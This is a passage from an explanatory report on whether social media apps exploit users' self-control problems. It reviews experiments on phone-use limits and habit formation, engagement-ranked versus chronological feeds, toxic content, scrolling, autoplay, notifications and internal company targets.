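The limits cut use by 16%, about half of the headline figure. The other half comes from an economic model of what would happen if people lived without temptation for long enough to change their habits. In a simplified version, a person's use at any time is

hours per day = (appeal + habit + temptation − price) / 2.68

with everything in the brackets measured in dollars per hour. Appeal is how much the person likes the apps apart from any habit, and habit grows with past use. Temptation counts when the person picks up the phone but not when they plan ahead. The apps are free, so the price is normally zero.

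The number 2.68 comes from the payments, which work like a price of $2.50 an hour and cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours (2.50/0.93 ≈ 2.68). The researchers assume that the limits remove temptation completely. In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, so temptation comes to 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would reduce use to the amount people would choose for themselves in advance.

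The strength of the habit comes from how slowly people returned to their old ways after the payments stopped. The 19 and 12 minutes imply that each extra minute of daily use, if it continues indefinitely, creates demand for about another 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes create further demand in turn, so the long-run effect of temptation is

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

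and 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

Nobody observed the second half of this effect. If the model were right, the limits should have become more effective over the 12 weeks as habits weakened, but the reduction shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that motivation may have faded or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If habit didn't amplify the effect of temptation at all, the estimated share of unwanted use would be nearer 16%.

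Under other assumptions, 31% looks low. People who extend their limits are presumably still tempted to some extent, and most of the alternative calculations in the paper give a larger share of unwanted use. Participants' own answers at the start fall between the two figures. 42% were content with the time they spent on their phones, and almost nobody wanted more. The rest wanted to cut it by 34% on average, or about a fifth of phone time across the whole sample.

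The experiment also partly tests people's foresight, which in Kleinberg's model determines whether they can end up worse off with the platform than without it. Participants who had neither payments nor limits used the apps 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted. This error was only 4%, but they had just seen their recent usage and could earn money for an accurate prediction. In the study's economic model, the error implies that people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter. People therefore seem to predict how long they will use the apps fairly well, but they can still be wrong about whether that time will be worth it.

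Unwanted use varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. (The earlier paper put the first group at 26%.) The researchers inferred these differences from how strictly participants chose to limit their own use. Someone who overused an app without recognising it would set no limit and so appear to have no problem.

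### Overusing something worth having

The researchers put the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Each unwanted minute is worth less to people than whatever else they would have done with it, and the gap grows from almost nothing for the first minute to $1.09 an hour for the last. The average gap is half of that, so the daily loss from 0.405 hours of overuse is ½ × 0.405 × $1.09, or about 22 cents. The three-week total is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year.

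The benefits look much larger. The 2026 brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. That surplus comes from the whole day's use, while the loss comes only from the last part of it. The teacher might get a lot out of half an hour of news from friends and then lose a little on the quarrels that follow. If the model's formula held down to zero use, the 129 minutes a day that the average participant wanted would be worth about $6, against 22 cents lost on the other 24 minutes. Nobody tested prices high enough to confirm the $6, but it would have to be more than 25 times too high for the loss to outweigh the benefit.

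The balance will be worse for some people. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the unwanted time, so someone with twice as many unwanted minutes loses four times as much. In the baseline survey, 19% of participants said their phone made their life worse, though most said it made life better. The calculation leaves out any effect that builds up over years. Allcott and colleagues note that after a long period of lower use, people might find more peace of mind or miss online contact with friends and family.

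Consumer surplus is a flawed measure of benefit because it measures what one person would lose by leaving while everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, both platforms made the students better off. But the total turned negative once the researchers counted the cost of being a non-user when others are on the platform, and large shares of active users preferred that the platform didn't exist. These results are a reason to doubt the large estimates of benefit. They aren't evidence of exploited weakness, though, because a student with perfect self-control may still use a platform to avoid being left out.

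### Whether people feel better with less

Both treatments in the 2020 experiment reduced the problems people reported with their phones, such as losing sleep or using them mindlessly. They had a small effect on general well-being. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary), and the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from better concentration. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

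Researchers have also paid people to quit a platform temporarily. An earlier experiment by some of the same economists, with four weeks off Facebook, also found a gain of 0.09. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study, run with Meta on about 35,000 users in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant at the study's threshold after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

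These gains are small, equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, the average psychological treatment, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness, achieves a gain of 0.27. The largest gain in any group of Instagram users was 0.11, among women aged 18 to 24, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger people.

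News coverage of shorter breaks has been more hopeful. Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025) reports that young adults had fewer mental health symptoms after cutting down on social media for a week, and mentions a recent meta-analysis that links limits on social media to higher well-being. But the one-week study had no randomly assigned comparison group, and several psychologists quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) thought it of limited value for that reason. Participants may have felt better because they expected to, or because they signed up at a bad moment and would have recovered anyway.

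Deactivation is also an imprecise test of overuse, because it removes wanted minutes along with unwanted ones. A small average effect could combine a real gain from losing the unwanted minutes with a real loss from losing the wanted ones. Allcott and colleagues also found that deactivation cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so most of the saved time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent all of the saved time on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with their substitutes, and provides little evidence about replacing a feed with sleep. A mood survey can also miss the harm, since the teacher may regret a lost evening without being any more depressed that month.

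### Whom the 31% describes

Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisements for the 2020 experiment clicked on them. Participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall. Adjusting for these differences raises the estimate of unwanted use, but no adjustment can correct for traits the researchers didn't record. The researchers also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, about 5% of the initial sample, and some of these people probably had the most unwanted use.

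The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. They recalled wanting to cut back by a fairly similar amount in 2019, so the pandemic may not have changed the result much.

The way people came to set limits matters more. In the surveys, participants worked through how long they would ideally spend on each app and were then encouraged to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. Phones and platforms already have such limits, usually deep in a settings menu, and few people use them. Most of these built-in limits also let users override them immediately, when the temptation is strongest.

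The 31% is an estimate for one group of adults, aged 18 to 64, and for six apps as they were in 2020. The main effects were similar among participants under 30, but the study did not test children and younger teenagers, who may be worse at judging their own self-control and may also get more out of these apps. TikTok was not among the six apps, and short-video feeds have since spread to most platforms, which could have changed both the kind and the amount of unwanted use.

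### Whether to call it addiction

The paper's title uses "addiction" in the economic sense of habit formation combined with self-control problems. Cigarettes fit this definition, and the experiment's results indicate that social media does too. Habit alone is not enough, because it may reflect something useful, such as learning or building up a circle of friends.

This definition has no threshold for severity. It covers a person whose use keeps them from holding down a job, but also one who spends five minutes a day more than planned and whose use today slightly raises their use next month. The survey's criteria are also easy to meet. One question was about checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% of participants often or always did. Overall, 84% often or always had at least one component of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one component of severe addiction.

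Clinicians define addiction more narrowly. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, describes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people have difficulty controlling a behaviour and persist in it despite harmful consequences. It has no such diagnosis for social media, although the World Health Organization has recognised a disorder for video games. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), says researchers are divided. Some see enough loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms and persistence despite harm to justify a diagnosis. Others object that the evidence for dependence in the brain is weak, that the evidence relies on self-reports, and that many heavy users function normally unless they already had other problems.

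Nesi would keep the word "addiction" for the small number of people whose use seriously impairs their lives and who can't stop. She argues that this also strengthens the case against the platforms, because calling everyone with a phone an addict shifts attention from the product's design to its users' diagnosis. The platforms face thousands of lawsuits over addictive design. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article and opposes those lawsuits, agrees with her about the label.

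Nesi's usage seems better for public debate, because most people associate "addiction" with nicotine or heroin. The 13% of participants with over 100 unwanted minutes a day may not be her small group, since minutes don't measure whether someone's life is impaired. But the claim that platforms exploit weaknesses doesn't depend on calling this use addiction, since a healthy person can still spend 48 unwanted minutes a day on social media.

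### How much of it optimisation caused

The 2020 experiment changed what it cost people to use the apps and how easily they could limit themselves, but it left the feeds as the companies had built them. Its results therefore support the first step of the claim, that people depart from their own wishes in predictable ways, but don't show how much of the departure comes from tuning for engagement. If the model is right, tuning accounts for at most 48 unwanted minutes a day in this sample, and possibly far fewer.

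People have trouble with self-control in many parts of life that don't involve A/B testing. When asked what they did too much or too little of, participants agreed most widely that they exercised too little, and they also thought they watched too much television. The limits they set on web browsers also suggest this. Those limits would have cut browsing by 10 minutes a day, second only to Facebook at 20, even though a browser has no feed of its own (people can open feeds in it).

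To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the product itself. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on distinguishing engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict their time. Both kinds increase time spent, much as span and moreishness both lengthen a session in Kleinberg's model. Researchers could tell them apart by letting users set their own limits. If people who randomly receive a new feature set tighter limits than people without it, the feature has probably added time they don't want. Companies already test features on random groups of users, so they would only need to offer the limits to both groups.

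## What engagement ranking selects and what users say they want

Several groups of researchers have tested the effect of changing only how a feed is ranked. Most compared a platform's usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Critics expect engagement-based ranking to favour anger and hostility, and a 2023 audit of Twitter found that it did. The researchers also asked users whether they wanted the posts the ranking had chosen.

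### Three explanations for an angry feed

Suppose that five of the first ten posts in the teacher's feed are angry. The teacher may follow angry people. Or the available posts may be calmer overall, and the ranking may put the angry ones first because they attract clicks. Even then, they may be posts the teacher is glad to see and would have picked by hand. The feed looks like exploitation only if the ranking put the angry posts there and the teacher, on reflection, doesn't want them.

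Older studies found that emotional posts get more likes and shares. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) object that many of these studies ignored whom people follow, so the pattern could come entirely from users' own choice of accounts. Comparing a user's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one deals with that objection. Suppose three in ten posts are angry in the chronological feed and five in ten are angry in the ranked feed. The first three reflect the accounts the user follows, and the algorithm added the other two. But the user might welcome those two. Users can follow a journalist but can't ask for only the journalist's angriest posts, so to find out whether they want such posts, researchers have to ask them about the posts themselves.

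| Comparison | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Popular posts with unpopular ones | Very little | People follow emotional accounts |
| Engagement-based feed with chronological feed | That current follows explain the whole difference | Users want the more emotional posts |
| Engagement-based feed with users' ratings of each post | That the feed simply gives users what they say they want | Users' answers differ from their considered wishes |

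The chronological comparison has two other weaknesses. Twitter's algorithmic feed in 2023 also added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of a wider choice of posts as well as a different order. Past recommendations may also have led the teacher to follow those angry accounts. The chronological feed would then already reflect some of the algorithm's influence, and the comparison would understate it.

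### Extreme videos on YouTube

Research on YouTube had the same difficulty. Many critics suspected that its recommendations gradually led viewers to extreme political videos. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found seven studies of this question, and six implicated the recommender. One of them found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but that doesn't show how many people followed that path. Another tracked what participants watched and found that 9.2% had seen a video from an extremist channel, though this doesn't establish that a recommendation led them to it.

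*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes two later studies of how viewers arrived at videos. Hosseinmardi and co-authors followed the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often came through links on other sites. Chen and co-authors found that few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to be subscribers already. Both results suggest that the viewers went looking for this material.

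Other researchers have used "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as viewers and follow a trail of recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Recommendations became slightly more extreme along the trail, with the average moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts that started on the far left and from +0.77 to +0.79 for those that started on the far right. A scripted account has no psychological weaknesses, so this method can't show how a susceptible person would respond to the same recommendations.

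These studies are evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely turned moderate viewers into extremists. They are less informative about whether the recommender introduced people to channels they later subscribed to, a possibility *Short-term exposure* leaves open.

### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues ran their audit from February 11 to 27, 2023, with 806 American Twitter users recruited on a paid survey site. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. At the time, Twitter's ranking combined predictions of about ten kinds of engagement.

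Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while covering the page so that they couldn't read it. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether the tweet was political. If it was, they also judged its leaning, whether it expressed hostility to a political out-group (people on the other side of politics from the author), and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

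The table gives the average difference between the two feeds, measured in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
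| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the engagement-based feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The engagement-based feed also contained more sadness and anxiety. To check the participants' judgements, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

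Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement-based feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms keep the changes that bring people back.

Participants' answers about which tweets they wanted bear most directly on exploitation, and they differed between political tweets and tweets in general. Participants wanted the political tweets in the engagement-based feed less than those in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the engagement-based selection, presumably because it did better with non-political material. Twitter's tests had found that engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. More use therefore went with slightly more satisfaction for tweets overall, but with modestly less for political tweets.

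The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Answering many questions about some twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The audit also covers only a single moment in each person's feed.

The audit took place at an unusual time, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data for 376 participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and in the engagement-based feeds of 179. The algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification status, posting style, and replies and retweets from Musk. Accounts that posted more agitating material did gain visibility. These are correlations,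 but they suggest that the feed reflected the prominence of the platform's owner as well as the psychology of its users.

### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to construct a hypothetical feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the feed, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tested alternatives on people's own feeds.

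The stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's engagement-based feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

The improvement has a drawback, because nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the proportion of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Participants felt no better about the two sides than with the engagement-based feed.

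Milli and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility to out-groups without increasing the share of agreeable political content. This variant relies on a judgement about which posts are good for public debate, as well as on what users say they want.

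These results both support and complicate an influential hypothesis by the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues. They argue that people learn from others by paying special attention to "PRIME" information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional. This can help a community, according to an article in Scientific American, because noticing people who break moral norms lets others sanction them, which helps maintain cooperation. But online, people can fake prestige, and algorithms that reward attention produce too much moral condemnation, which leads to conflict. *Algorithm-mediated social learning* (Brady, 2026), the abstract of a talk, argues that the resulting picture of politics is unrepresentative because people and algorithms learn from each other.

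The Twitter audit fits the emotional part of the hypothesis. It fits the in-group part less well, because people asked for more of their own side when they answered deliberately. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that users favoured their own racial or religious group in quick behaviour but hardly at all in their ratings. Political loyalty may differ because people still hold it on reflection. A feed that amplifies it would then not be exploiting a lapse in self-control, though it might still be bad for public debate.

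### Switching the algorithm off and on

The audit compared two feeds at one moment, but other experiments have changed people's feeds for weeks or months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those who kept the usual algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, according to the research team's summary, Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut daily use by about a fifth.

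Its effects on content were mixed. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, which agrees with the Twitter audit. But political content rose by 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed. On Instagram, uncivil content didn't fall. Engagement-based ranking therefore doesn't always favour politics or unreliable sources, and the rest of a platform's formula and rules also matter.

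The result on untrustworthy sources may also make Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it is. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in response to the study, shows that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feeds that the study used for comparison.

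The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation over issues, or affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment in which cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. In another experiment, removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and left users knowing less about the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation.

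*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

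Switching the algorithm on increased a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of the people who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation, and neither had a detectable effect on well-being.

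Gauthier and colleagues propose that people keep following the accounts they find through the algorithm. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. After seven weeks, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it introduced. This also weakens the argument that subscriptions to extreme YouTube channels reflect the viewer's own choice, since a recommendation may have prompted the subscription.

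The asymmetry may also arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed respond differently from those who left the default alone. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but can't rule out differences in personality. The direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023, where the algorithm promoted conservative posts to users of all parties. A feed that amplified both sides might move people in opposite directions, with no average effect.

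### Why feeds change more than attitudes

A large change in one kind of content can make little difference to what a person sees. Uncivil posts made up about 3.2% of Facebook feeds, so cutting them by 43% removes between one and two posts in every hundred. Facebook and Instagram are also only two of many sources of political information, and by 2020 most users had years of experience with politics and with these platforms, so three months of a slightly different feed is a weak treatment.

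The chronological feed on Facebook had less incivility and more content from moderate friends, which might reduce hostility, but it also had more political content and more posts from unreliable sources, which might increase it. These effects could partly cancel out.

Some of the contrast comes from what researchers measured. In the Twitter audit, people reported how a tweet made them feel about the other side immediately after reading it, while Guess and colleagues measured attitudes over three months. Contempt provoked by a tweet may fade within hours. Partisanship is also much harder to shift than an opinion about a current investigation, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events but none on partisanship.

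More targeted changes can affect even affective polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved only posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds on X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that it involved 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. The experiment changed their feelings towards the opposing party within days. Replacing a whole feed with a chronological one may change too much at once to show the effect of this kind of content.

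Like A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach everybody. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too.

Whether a feed changes people's attitudes matters little to the claim that it exploits them. A feed can keep the teacher up until half past midnight without changing any of the teacher's political opinions, and someone whom a feed has persuaded of something may be glad of it.

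### Whether hostile content holds people against their wishes

The audit and the chronological-feed experiments show what the algorithm selects and that people use the algorithmic feed more, but not that hostile posts cause the extra use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if software estimated that at least three in ten people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to put them off a discussion.

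The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that these users would have seen. An index of their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) on Facebook in the browser, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so a platform that removes toxic content may lose users' time to one that doesn't.

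Hiding posts from an optimised feed might reduce engagement whatever the posts contain. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that cutting like-minded content on Facebook had no effect on time spent, even though this change also departed from the optimised ranking. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that didn't use an optimised feed. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18%. They earned nothing extra for clicking, so the researchers attribute the effect to curiosity.

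Seeing less toxic content also led users to post less of it. The toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. An experiment in India, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), suggests that this effect is limited. Users there shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and only partly because they became less inclined to share toxic ones.

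Some content may attract people's attention against their wishes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, on seeing one, can't resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. Showing this user more toxic posts would raise their engagement and make them worse off. To see whether people are like this, the researchers asked participants how much money they would require to read similar posts in a future task. Someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

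The answer depended on the kind of toxicity. There was suggestive evidence that people had to be paid more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they found the hateful post less entertaining. They required no extra payment to read a post with swearing, and found it more entertaining than the milder version. The finding on hateful posts fits exploitation, but the finding on swearing looks like ordinary enjoyment, even though a toxicity filter would count both posts as toxic. These results come from the January 2025 version of the paper. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the abstract in May 2026, keeping the finding about curiosity but no longer mentioning welfare.

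Amplified emotion does not by itself prove exploitation. A reader may want news that makes them angry about a real injustice, and a feed with no anger could leave people worse informed. An algorithm may also pick angry posts for reasons that have little to do with anyone's self-control, such as the popularity of the accounts that post them.

The Twitter audit comes closer to showing exploitation than a count of angry words could, because participants said they didn't want the political tweets that the algorithm chose. They seem to have been fairly candid about liking hostility aimed at their opponents, since attacks on the other side remained about as common in the stated-preference feed as before. If participants had rejected the political tweets because doing so sounds respectable, their answers should have removed those attacks too.

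The audit compares averages, though, and did not track what each person did with each tweet. A stronger test would record which posts users lingered on or replied to, and ask them the next day whether they were glad to have seen them. If people often wished they had skipped the posts they spent longest on, and engagement-based ranking showed them more of these posts, their choice of accounts or a considered preference for angry posts could not easily explain the result.

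## Endless scrolling, autoplay and the evidence heard in court

A ranking formula determines which post comes next, while the interface determines how it arrives and whether anything prompts the user to stop first. In Kleinberg's model, a change of interface can raise moreishness even if the content stays the same. Suppose that autoplay raises moreishness from 1/2 to 2/3 in the first example. The average session then grows from six items to seven, and the user's benefit falls from 4 to 3. But autoplay also saves people effort when they want the next item, so only experiments can show whether it helps or harms them overall.

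American states and families have argued in court that social media companies chose such features to hook children. New Santa Ana (2024) summarises the states' 2023 allegations against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The states said endless scrolling discouraged young users from trying to regulate themselves, and constant alerts drew them back during school and at night.

### Scrolling and autoplay

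Endless scrolling loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Critics think it works through inattention. The end of a page or chapter is a natural moment to decide whether to go on, and someone who never reaches an end may never consider stopping.

Two small experiments support the part about inattention. Baughan and colleagues (2022), in *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"*, gave 43 Americans a modified version of Twitter and asked them during use how absorbed they were. Some versions included labels marking where new posts ended, lists that divided the feed, or reminders of time spent. These changes reduced absent-minded scrolling, which some participants described as a pleasant break and others felt was a waste of time. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer had 30 people use either an endless feed or one that required a reaction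 to each post before showing the next. People remembered more posts when they had to react, but most found it frustrating.

Neither experiment compared endless scrolling with numbered pages on a commercial platform, and better memory for posts does not necessarily mean less regret. The evidence therefore only suggests that endless scrolling dulls attention, and the evidence that it adds unwanted time is weaker.

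Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, relying on people's tendency to stick with the default. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay with 76 American Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Turning it off reduced average daily viewing and average session length. Participants disagreed about whether the feature's drawbacks outweighed its convenience.

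This is fairly good evidence about viewing time, although the sample was small and participants knew about the change. It is weaker evidence about regret, but turning autoplay off adds only a small obstacle, since someone who badly wants the next episode can start it with one press of a button. If people stop watching when they have to press a button, they either valued the next episode very little at that moment or would have kept watching without deciding to. In both cases, they probably lose little when autoplay is off by default.

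### Notifications and like counts

A notification prompts an unplanned visit, and it may appeal to curiosity, habit or a feeling that someone is waiting for a reply. Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to different delivery schedules for two weeks. Those who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. Those who received none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something.

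The effect on time spent is less clear. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker et al., 2024) found that neither screen time nor the frequency of checking fell when people were asked to disable notifications for a week. People may check more often unprompted when they can't rely on alerts. Facebook's analytics team reported in 2022 that sending some users fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but that use was higher after about a year. A company that relied on two-week tests would have kept sending the extra notifications, although they annoyed users and did not serve its own long-run interest.

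Visible like counts are supposed to work through social comparison. Lee and colleagues (2020) gave adolescents either few or many likes in a mock social media task, regardless of what they had posted. Those who received few felt more rejected and reported more negative emotions. But when Instagram hid like counts from other users in a large trial called Project Daisy, its staff saw no change in overall measures of well-being, according to internal slides that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. Users could still see their own like counts, so the trial did not remove the experience that Lee and colleagues had studied. The experiments show that getting few likes can hurt, but they give little reason to expect that hiding the public count would make people much happier or reduce their use.

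### The comparison with slot machines

Critics often liken a feed to a slot machine because users never know whether the next swipe will bring something good. The comparison comes from research on animals. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), by the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, reported that pigeons usually paused after each reward when food came after a fixed number of pecks. When the number was unpredictable, they pecked quickly and steadily, with hardly any pause.

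If every tenth peck brings food, a bird that has just eaten is ten pecks from its next meal, so this is a good time to rest. If each peck instead has a one-in-ten chance of bringing food, the expected wait is always ten pecks, whether the bird has just eaten or has just failed nine times in a row, so no moment is better for stopping than any other. The same is true for a user who has a one-in-ten chance of finding a very good post with each swipe.

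Likes appear to work as rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that they tended to post again sooner when likes had been arriving at a higher rate, as models of reward learning in animals predict. An experiment that varied the rate of likes found the same effect. However, these results concern how often people post, and the effect depended on the average rate of likes, so a steady and entirely predictable supply could have produced the same behaviour.

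A feed also differs from a slot machine. Gamblers pay for each spin and may keep playing to recover their losses. The machine's odds ignore the player's tastes, while a ranking system tries to fill the feed with posts the user will respond to, which makes good posts more frequent and less surprising. If uncertainty were the main attraction, a company could lengthen sessions by scattering dull posts among the good ones. To test this, researchers would need to show two groups the same posts, with the best ones at regular intervals for one group and at random for the other. The research on rewards describes the pattern of a feed quite well, but has yet to show that unpredictability, rather than the quality of the posts, keeps people scrolling against their wishes.

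### Time-spent targets and knowledge of harm

Company records are the best evidence about intent, and some show that managers deliberately tried to increase the time people spent on their products. In 2012, YouTube's managers set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day, roughly ten times the level at the time, and reached it in 2016. At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors an Instagram document with milestones for average daily use of 40 minutes in 2023, rising to 46 in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company used to give teams goals for time spent but had stopped.

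A target for time shows which proxy a company chose, but not that anyone meant to reach it by exploiting users' weaknesses, since better videos would also raise viewing. Evidence of what staff learned afterwards is more informative. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research in which about one user in eight described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. In 2019 Facebook's researchers had published a much lower estimate, that at most 3.1% of American users had a problem, but they counted only people who reported both a serious effect on their lives and difficulty controlling their use.

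In October 2024, journalists found that they could read passages from TikTok's documents that Kentucky had blacked out in its lawsuit against the company. TikTok had identified 260 videos as the point at which a new user was likely to form a habit. At eight seconds a video, that takes about 35 minutes. The number does not establish a threshold for addiction, although Kentucky's lawyers treated it as one. People who like an app watch more videos and are more likely to return, so a number like this would exist even if watching had no effect on habits.

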